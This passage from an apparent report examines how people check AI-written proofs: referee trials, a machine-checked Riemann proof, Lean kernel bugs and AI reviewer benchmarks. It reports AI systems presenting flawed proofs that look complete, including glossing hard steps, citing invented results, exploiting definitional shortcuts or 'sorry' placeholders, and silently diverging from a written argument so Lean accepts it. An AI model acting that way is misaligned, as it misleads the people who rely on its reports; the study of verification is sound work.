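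The referees did most of their reviewing at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. If all 30 worked eight hours on both days and did no more reviewing afterwards, they had between four and six hours for each review, compared with the 26 minutes it takes to read 12 pages. Most of them also judged several answers to the same problem, which gave them an advantage over journal referees.

The human solutions show again that a proof's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. All were at most eight pages long, but the contributors had needed three or four hours to solve one problem and four to five months to solve another. Checking a proof can be easier than finding one, but a referee who found no errors in an AI solution to the problem that took months still said that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

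A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers defined an error as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to check the correction. Of the 39 proofs, 17 passed, three needed major revisions and the referees rejected 19.

Abouzaid and colleagues say that the AI systems often wrote out the routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes with a claim that they followed from "standard arguments". An expert who turns straight to the hard step will notice this quickly. A less expert reader, after pages of careful and correct detail, may trust the proof more than it deserves.

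Referees also reported citations that were wrong, irrelevant or invented in at least 12 of the 39 submissions. In one, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. It attributed that theorem to the problem's own author, but the paper it cited contains no such theorem. In another, the same model cited a real result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows exceptions. That difference was the whole difficulty of the problem, and Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have had trouble spotting the error. Referees who accept cited results without checking them, as many do for human authors, would have missed both errors.

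The dubious proofs probably took longest to judge. One solution cited a "fact" that is not in the literature, and the referees spent a lot of time trying to prove it before deciding that it was probably true but needed substantial work. A referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix the problems in another solution.

In its third batch, whose results came out in October 2026, First Proof began to penalize submissions that wasted referees' time. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect proof could get a negative score, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result got zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for the five systems. ProofCouncil, an academic system, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Siege submitted nothing for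 five problems and solved three of the others. As AI proofs become more reliable, referees will have fewer wrong ones to diagnose, but they will still have to check the correct ones to confirm them.

### Two AI results that experts checked

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. The model constructed sets of points for which this number grows at least as fast as *n* to some fixed power greater than 1.

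The only way to check the result was to follow the proof, because trying examples would have been useless. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, published the same day, Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) calculate that one such power is roughly 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With that exponent, the lower bound reaches twice the number of points only when the number of points has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits.

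Daniel Litt, one of the nine, knew the relevant number theory and checked the proof at OpenAI's request. Litt says it did not take long to become convinced. Another of the nine thinks the checking went smoothly because the argument fits into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. The version in the paper is simpler than the model's. For example, Will Sawin found that one prime number was enough where the model had used many.

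*Automation Without Understanding* (2026) says that the nine mathematicians verified the argument, and cites Timothy Gowers's remark that it deserved a place in the *Annals*. But Gowers says in the joint paper that he lacks the background to assess the proof in detail. He was giving the kind of quick opinion on importance that journals ask of senior mathematicians. Litt and others with the right expertise did the checking, so the paper's nine names don't amount to nine independent checks. A machine check has since added stronger evidence. For *Beyond the Library* (2026), researchers formalised the proof in 14,831 lines of Lean, assuming two earlier theorems whose statements they compared with the sources by hand.

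Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that the same experts could have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for it as they spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution. That time included simplifying and extending the proof as well as checking it. Wood also warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians are not ready for this.

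The second case took longer to check than to produce. AdaBoost is a machine-learning method that combines many weak rules into a strong one by repeatedly changing the weights on its training examples. Researchers asked in 2012 whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) shows with a counterexample that they don't always. The counterexample came mainly from GPT-5.4 Pro in about two weeks, and verifying it took more than a month.

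GPT-5.4 Pro spent 12.5 of its 64 hours of work on verification. Asking models to criticise the proof removed some false claims but did not catch every error. Wang says the human review took so long mainly because the model's writing had gaps and ambiguities, and calls the work extremely tedious because the argument is long, intricate and closely tied to a computer calculation.

In that calculation, one program checks 16 mathematical statements in exact arithmetic, and a second, written with different software, checks the main inequalities again. The programs share a specification and some code, so a mistake in the specification would affect both. Wang therefore lists each statement beside the part of the proof that uses it, so that readers can compare them.

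Later AI models simplified the result, cutting the counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500, but Wang had already verified and submitted the harder version. Wang still thinks checking the proof was far less work than finding one without AI would have been.

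## How much reading does a machine-checked proof save?

Wang's month of checking went largely into following somebody else's steps, as did the four years of work by a dozen referees on the Kepler conjecture. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that takes over this work by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language. A person still has to read part of the code, but that part is usually much shorter than the proof.

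### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Consider the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. To put it into Lean, somebody first has to define "even", for example by saying that *n* is even if *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. The formal statement, which is the theorem as written in Lean's language, then says that if *a* and *b* are even, so is *a* + *b*. The proof has three steps:

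1. Since *a* and *b* are even, there are whole numbers *k* and *m* with *a* = *k* + *k* and *b* = *m* + *m*.
2. So *a* + *b* = (*k* + *k*) + (*m* + *m*), which the rules for rearranging sums turn into (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*).
3. So *k* + *m* is the number that the definition requires, and *a* + *b* is even.

An author can write this in a line or two of code, which Lean expands into a complete chain of elementary steps. A small separate program, the kernel, then checks whether each step correctly applies a rule of logic or an earlier theorem. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Most of the earlier theorems come from Lean's shared library, Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

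The kernel can't test whether the definition is right, so somebody has to read it to notice an error. If a typing error had turned it into "*n* = *k* + *m* for some whole numbers *k* and *m*", every number would count as even, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

A longer proof therefore takes more computer time to check but no more human time, as long as the statement stays the same. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, argues in terms of software that once the statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

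### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and it came without a paper that a person could read.

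*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the written version as 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said it ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later called that figure a joke. At the 400 words per page and 182 words per minute assumed for other proofs, reading the written version once would take about 2,200 hours, or more than a working year. Inspecting the Lean code at 200 lines an hour, the recommended rate for code reviews, would take about 42 working years.

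Yet certification took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared on 21 November that both the statement and the proof were correct. They based this on four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published eight days before the release, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), for anyone faced with Lean code written by AI:

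- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

This is the question a person has to answer, and for the Riemann hypothesis it was easy. Mathlib already contained the two-line statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one.

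Even a short statement can be wrong. Fermat's last theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Buzzard gives a natural-looking Lean version that uses "natural numbers" instead. In Lean these include 0, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Somebody would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement and failed. An error that makes a statement too easy, like the faulty definition of "even", is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. AI systems do find such errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a project with many AI agents in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks through a shortcut in a definition.

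Some statements are long too. Stating the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. This year the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Stating the classification takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 28 hours to read them and, if the figures for code review carry over, would miss nearly half of any errors.

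Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups on the list, and says the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence that no wrong definition left a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and nobody could prove it. But the proof would not reveal a wrong definition that added groups that don't belong, since the extra groups would only make the theorem easier to prove.

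### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Lean compiles the code by processing every file and checking every proof, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. The Riemann code took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and all of them got the same exported proof.

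A Lean proof can compile even when it is incomplete, because the placeholder "sorry" makes Lean accept a result without proof. An audit described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* rejected 19 of 44 compiled AI proofs for relying on it. Lean can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem, so a person doesn't have to search for them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

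Code can also redefine a familiar term, so that a theorem doesn't mean what it seems to. To rule this out, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file that states the Riemann hypothesis using Mathlib alone. Two independent programs then compared that statement with the theorem Alpöge's code proves, and the statements matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used in the proof matched the official one byte for byte.

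### Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it's even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it's odd, you always reach 1. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. He and colleagues fixed the bug an hour after somebody reported it.

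The usual precaution is to run the proof through a second checker written by someone else. One such checker, nanoda, also accepted the Collatz disproof, but only in a version that was a week out of date. That version had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed. An OpenAI system specialised for security then searched for more bugs and found several other mistakes in the official kernel, all of which nanoda caught.

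Lean has since gained a checker, con-leche, with a machine-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, provides a further check.

The Riemann proof went through all of these. The checkers worked on an exported file containing only the proof, so any malicious code in the original could not affect them. On Sutherland's machines, nanoda took 28 minutes using 80 processor threads, and con-leche took three minutes and 15 seconds using 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof. An updated con-leche accepted the proof.

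A few days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof almost completely, cutting it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the new version passed six checkers in a five-hour run. Its theorem statements were identical to the old ones, so nobody had to check them again.

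### OpenAI's 722 papers

Most machine-checked results get much less scrutiny than the Riemann hypothesis. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, which claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Buzzard says that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and in the same post counts 290 theorems with code. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) say in *The Industrialization of Noise* that OpenAI described 162 papers as machine-verified. These figures probably count different things, since a paper can include Lean code without having its main theorem checked.

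For about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so a reader who relied on the words "Lean code available" would have trusted a main theorem that no machine had checked. One paper presents a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the fifth section. OpenAI said that the code went with the paper, not that it proved the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete.

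OpenAI has retracted three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. That is under 1% of the papers without code, but a month of scattered reading by outsiders isn't enough to estimate an error rate. Buzzard has no reason to expect failures in the papers with code, but says that nobody has yet gone through the four questions for many of them.

### When the theorem is right and the paper may not be

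Even if a paper's main theorem passes all four questions, the written proof could still be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The statement is true, but the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model silently used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean accepted the result.

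This is expected, given how people use these systems. The AI keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and that process doesn't test whether the code still follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The paper bounds one quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the result has, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five more, so it is weaker. For another bound, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is right and don't say that the paper is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound has to check its proof by reading it.

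Finding such mismatches by hand is slow. GPT-6 Astra took a little over three minutes to describe each of these two, even though the prompts already named the suspect passage.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than the halting problem, a standard example of a problem no program can solve in general. This limits any method that has to work for every possible text, but it doesn't prevent a person or an AI from comparing a particular paper with its code.

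### The cost of writing a formal proof

Machine checking saves reading only if somebody has written the formal proof, and until recently writing one took far longer than checking a paper by hand. In 2008 Hales estimated that formalizing a page took about a week. Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison wrote in 2014 that an experienced person could formalize half a page to a page a day, and Daniel Bernstein estimated in 2025 that a paper took a few weeks.

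AI has changed this in the past year. In February 2026, a collaborator suggested to Taylor that language models could formalise their papers, and within a month they had formalised two joint papers in Lean (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*).

| Year | Estimate | Hours for a 20-page paper | Compared with 44 minutes of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | One week per page | 800 | 1,090 times |
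| 2014 | Half a page to a page per day | 160 to 320 | 220 to 440 times |
| 2025 | A few weeks per paper | 120, if "a few" means three | 160 times |
| 2026 | Two papers in a month, with AI (Taylor) | 80 at most, if one person did nothing else | 110 times at most |

The table assumes a 40-hour week and an eight-hour day. The rows cover different kinds of mathematics, so the trend is rough. The last figure surely overstates the human effort, since the AI wrote the code. Taylor says the process has become much easier since February.

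The change is bigger for the largest projects. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took 20 person-years and about 500,000 lines, whereas Anthropic's system produced its 13 million lines on Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI code is often padded. People pruned an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from 500,000 lines to 200,000.

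As proofs become easier to write, more of the human work is reading statements. Taylor found that about ten hours of classes were enough to check with confidence that the papers' statements in Lean matched those in English. Taylor had helped to write these papers, though, and an outsider would first have to work out what the theorems mean.

### Is a proof that nobody has read any use?

DeMillo and Lipton think a machine-checked proof is almost worthless. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and using it. Their new paper applies this argument to AI and raises three objections: the formal statement may be wrong, the checkers are fallible software, and a proof that people can't read is useless even if it is correct.

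Buzzard largely agrees with the first. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians took another century to define the solids for which the formula holds. When a concept is new, getting the definition right may be most of the work, and a proof assistant can't do it. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because mathematicians had agreed on its statement for generations.

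The second objection is weaker. Users don't have to trust the AI model that wrote the proof, as DeMillo and Lipton say they must, because the kernel checks every step whoever wrote it. DeMillo and Lipton also blame the Collatz episode on blind spots that the checkers shared. Lean4lean, a third checker, did share one, because its developer had carried over the relevant part of the official kernel, but de Moura says that the bug in nanoda was unrelated. Hales answers a deeper worry, that Lean's logic itself might be inconsistent, by pointing to a 1997 result that Lean's logic and set theory with some extra axioms can each be translated into the other, so a mathematician who trusts those axioms has little additional reason to doubt Lean's logic.

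Readers must still trust a few short programs, but these check every theorem the same way, and many people have tried to break them. No team of human referees could offer comparable evidence about 60,000 pages. DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that the provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the Riemann proof passed in the month their paper appeared.

Their third objection is that a machine-checked proof transmits a single bit, verified or not verified. That bit is all someone needs when deciding whether to rely on a theorem, and Hales defends formal proof on this ground, as a source of reliability for science. But it doesn't help a student who hopes to learn a new method.

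In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) distinguishes checking a result from "digesting" it, and ranks three machine-checked results released the same day by how far people have digested them. The first, on the Euler equations for fluids, has a proof that people can read. The second, on Navier–Stokes, has a paper that is technically readable but needs proper rewriting. The Riemann proof ranks last because it existed only in Lean.

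People have begun trying to understand the proof, which is much slower than checking it. Two days after the release, Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and traces that inequality back to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A person could read the guide in about ten hours but would still have to rely on the Lean code for the central part.

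### Why most expert prose can't be formalised

Mathematics suits proof assistants because its terms have exact definitions and its conclusions follow from its premises. Other expert writing mostly lacks both. For example, the fact-checkers at the International Energy Agency were troubled by a phrase about a market expanding "aggressively". It can't be stated formally until someone decides what growth rate counts as aggressive. The report doesn't specify one, and a reader could reasonably dispute whatever rate was chosen.

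Even software, which is far more precise than prose, takes a great deal of work to formalize. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used AI agents to write a Lean copy of CPython, the program that runs most Python code. After 613,318 lines, they had covered 16% of it. Python has no exact written definition, so they had to test their copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A formal version of a medical report couldn't be tested this way, because the report can't be run to find out what its author meant.

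A proof assistant also can't check facts about the world. For the earlier claim that a drug would save 200 lives a year, Lean could confirm the multiplication. It could confirm the whole claim if somebody added the assumptions that the trial found the stated death rates, that it lasted a year and that the new patients resemble those in the trial. But those assumptions would be part of the formal statement, and a person would still have to read the trial report to check them.

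Most of the reasoning in such a report isn't deductive either. An engineer who writes that a crack "probably" came from fatigue is weighing evidence. To formalise that step, somebody would have to supply probabilities, which would be further assumptions to check.

For the 10,000-word report, redoing the calculations by hand took 1 hour 40 minutes of an estimated 15 hours 32 minutes. A machine could do that part, along with any of the 30 steps that are strictly logical. The nearly 14 hours spent on the citations would remain.

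## Can AI reviewers check long prose for people?

A language model can read the citations and informal reasoning that a proof assistant leaves to people, and it can return a list of errors in a report within minutes. Unlike Lean's kernel, however, an AI reviewer routinely misses errors and reports some that aren't there. How much time it saves depends on how many real errors it lists and how long a person takes to tell them from the false ones.

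Most tests of AI reviewers report the share of flags that are false. This differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct sentences that get flagged. If a reviewer reads 1,000 correct sentences and wrongly flags ten, its false alarm rate is 1%. But if it finds only five real errors, two-thirds of its flags are false, which is the figure that matters to the person checking them.

### Tests on whole papers

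In May 2025 even the best models were poor at finding errors in long papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 recent papers from ten scientific fields, containing errors that their authors had acknowledged or that had led to a retraction. The papers averaged 12,000 tokens, or roughly 9,000 words, nearly as long as the 10,000-word report. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its flags matched a listed error, although some of the others may have been right, since the list didn't necessarily include every error.

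A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in part of SPOT. That part had only 29 errors, all in equations or proofs, and the new grading program also accepted descriptions mathematically equivalent to the official one. Some of the retraction notices may also have been in the newer model's training data. So the improvement is probably real, but smaller than the difference between the two figures.

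*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on papers too new for any of the models to have seen. The researchers took 30 preprints of at most 20 pages, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had AI models plant 357 errors in copies of them, with no more than four in each copy. The errors ranged from a flipped sign on a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. The researchers also kept a clean copy of each paper to see what the reviewers would flag when there were no planted errors.

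The table gives detection rates per error for three of the reviewers. Skepthical, which the same researchers built, combines models from three companies, runs code to test numbers and always opens the cited papers.

| AI reviewer | Field | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | Astrophysics | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | Astrophysics | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
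| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | Astrophysics | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |
| Skepthical | Machine learning | 53% | 91% | 78% | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | Machine learning | 58% | 91% | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | Machine learning | 0% | 4% | 11% | 29% | 11% |

Both the model and the instructions greatly affected how many errors were found. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, found 28.8% with that request and 61.0% with detailed instructions. With the one-sentence request, it read each paper and replied. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs to test the papers' numbers and equations. Two small models that other researchers had trained specially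 for reviewing found less than 3%. To judge an AI review, a reader therefore needs to know which model was used and what instructions it was given.

The best systems did about as well in other fields. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Of the 11 systems listed, the best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Litvak also cites a University of Chicago group whose best set-up found 71.6% of planted errors across eight subjects.

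These rates are more than twice those of the *BMJ* referees, who found about 30% of major errors in nearly two hours. But nobody gave human referees the same papers, and errors written by one AI model may be easy for another to detect. AI models also did the marking. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check the marking for only one paper, and Litvak checked a sample. These models are all older than GPT-6, though, so current ones probably find more errors.

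### Counterexamples in mathematics papers

In October 2026 Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich and four colleagues looked for accidental errors in mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv. They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the papers' main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples, as Gehrunger describes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

A counterexample is easier to confirm than most flags, because a checker only has to work out whether the theorem fails in that one case. Gehrunger reports that every counterexample was checked and then classified by severity, but doesn't say whether people or software did this. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

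| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (6%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Minor: the error has a simple repair | 200 (30%) | 22 (16%) |
| Edge: the intention is clear, but the theorem fails as written | 183 (28%) | 30 (22%) |
| No counterexample found | 234 (36%) | 83 (61%) |

The 1.5% is only two of 137 papers, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If the earlier rate had held, a sample of this size would include two or fewer papers with major errors only about 1% of the time. The share of papers with any counterexample also fell, from 64% to 39%.

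Gehrunger thinks the likely reason is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. AI use was spreading. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that more than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged it in August and September, and about half of new mathematics papers did by late November. It describes even that as a substantial underestimate.

But Gehrunger also raises a less comforting explanation. AI may have written parts of the newer papers, and a model may be worse at finding errors in AI-written arguments. The newer papers could then be as bad as the old ones, with errors that the check no longer catches. The drop in flags doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Planting the same errors in human-written and AI-written proofs would be a better test.

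The search also can't catch an invalid proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. The 83 recent papers in which the model found nothing may still contain invalid proofs.

### A 940-page draft

None of these tests shows how detection changes with length. Zubeldia and colleagues left out papers of more than 20 pages to save money, and one of the systems they tested reads only the first 15 pages of a document. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested whether two older models would find 145 verified errors, and they found fewer when they received a paper's figures along with its text. When the prompt told one of the models to verify the paper, that model found 25% of the errors with or without figures, compared with 14% to 18% without the instruction. Extra material may therefore make errors harder for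 a model to find, at least when the prompt doesn't tell it to look for them.

In November 2026 AI users could try checking a far longer text. Hours after Alpöge released the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. It proposed a proof, written without AI, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original from the zeta function to a family of similar functions. Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) said that the Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying the draft for months and that it was "so far looking good". Vakil had hoped to give Masullo another year to polish the writing, but now asked people to check it quickly. At the speed assumed for other proofs, reading it once would take about 34 hours.

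About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. Torres (2026) quotes the update in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

Anyone who turns to the right page can see some of the gaps. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), describes a section on page 514 that consists of a heading and the note "Include section." Judging by the heading, the section was meant to put the pieces of the argument together, which may be the hardest part of the proof. Chapter 13, which should derive the hypothesis, is two pages long, and the full text of one of its theorems is "Let *F* be a number field". Chapter 14 then relies on a theorem that the draft never states. A reader on the forum LessWrong who ran an AI tool over the draft concluded that the first six chapters were mostly complete,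 but that the step from individual primes to all primes was missing. The reader considered that step almost equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

The draft was certainly incomplete, but nobody seems to have said publicly which of the mathematical problems reported to Vakil are real. Conrad said the manuscript was "undergoing major revision" before experts could judge whether the method works, according to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post citing *Scientific American*.

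The episode suggests that AI can quickly show people where a very long argument is incomplete, which could save them most of those 34 hours. It does not show that AI did in eight hours what an expert had failed to do in months, because Conrad had given Masullo extensive feedback and presumably knew which chapters were unfinished. The AI users were reading a draft that its author had not yet meant to publish. Finding a subtle flaw in a finished 940-page proof would be a much harder test. The episode also gives no detection rate, since people who ran a model and found nothing had little reason to write to Vakil.

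### The time it takes to judge the flags

A person still has to decide which of an AI reviewer's flags are right. If the reviewer raises *F* flags and each takes *m* minutes to judge, the person spends *F* × *m* minutes. If a share *s* of the flags is false, the person spends an average of *m*/(1 − *s*) minutes per real error found.

The number of flags varies greatly. Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clear claims of error, while Litvak counted every comment. The three minutes in the table is about how long Niwa and colleagues' annotators took per claim when someone had already collected the sources. The other two times are assumptions for flags that take more thought.

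| AI reviewer and papers | Flags per paper | At 3 minutes each | At 10 minutes each | At 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, machine learning (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 4.6 | 14 minutes | 46 minutes | 2 hours 18 minutes |
| Skepthical, astrophysics (Zubeldia and colleagues) | 7.1 | 21 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes | 3 hours 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8, psychology (Litvak) | 22.7 | 1 hour 8 minutes | 3 hours 47 minutes | 11 hours 21 minutes |
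| GPT-5.5 at high reasoning, psychology (Litvak) | 51.2 | 2 hours 34 minutes | 8 hours 32 minutes | 25 hours 36 minutes |

At ten minutes each, judging even five flags takes longer than reading the 10,000-word report, and judging 51 takes a full working day. Longer lists do catch more errors. GPT-5.5 found 19 more of the planted errors than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also made 285 more comments. That is 15 more comments for each extra planted error, which take two and a half hours to judge. The time per error of any kind would be shorter, because the papers presumably had errors of their own and some of the comments must have been about those.

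In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, less than 10% of most systems' flags on the clean copies were false. Skepthical had three false flags out of 106 in astrophysics. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. At 30 minutes per flag, a person would therefore need an average of 43 minutes to find each real mathematical error in astrophysics and 91 minutes in machine learning.

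The true shares of false flags may be higher, because AI models judged most of the flags and only clearly false ones counted as false. To judge the mathematics flags, the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module, which had helped to raise that system's flags. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on published AI papers. Human experts judged its flags more harshly, confirming 263 of the 316 they reviewed, which means that 17% were false.

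A flag can also be correct without being useful. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether published articles contained "clear errors". One, Gemma 3 27B, answered yes for almost every article. A manual check of some of the claims found that a few were plausible, some were wrong and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. A warning on nearly every article doesn't help an editor choose which ones to examine.

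The formula also assumes that true and false flags take equally long to judge, but false ones probably take longer. A person can confirm in seconds that two numbers contradict each other, but to reject a claim that a step fails, they have to work out why the step holds. If six of seven flags are true and take five minutes each, and the false one takes 40, the person spends 40 of the 70 minutes on the false flag.

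### When an AI reviewer finds nothing

If an AI reviewer flags nothing, the person has nothing to judge and may treat the report as checked even though the reviewer could have missed a flaw. Suppose that 20 of every 100 reports have a serious flaw, and that the AI reviewer never raises a false flag. With a 71% detection rate, it misses the flaw in about six of the 20. That leaves 86 reports without flags, of which 7% are flawed. With a 12% detection rate, it misses about 18, and 18% of the reports without flags are flawed, only slightly less than the 20% before the check.

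Those are the detection rates of Skepthical and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same astrophysics papers. An empty list from either would look the same to the user, who can judge how much to trust it only from a measured detection rate.

An AI reviewer's detection rate depends on the type of error and the field, so one overall rate isn't enough. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 80% of the wrong numbers in astrophysics papers but only 18% of the wrong citations. If it reported no errors in such a paper, that would be fairly good evidence that the numbers were right but poor evidence that the citations were. Its rate for citations rose to 58% in machine learning, partly because the models seem to know that literature better. The rate therefore has to be measured on texts similar to the one being checked, and none of these tests used engineering assessments or legal memos.

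### Errors that every model misses

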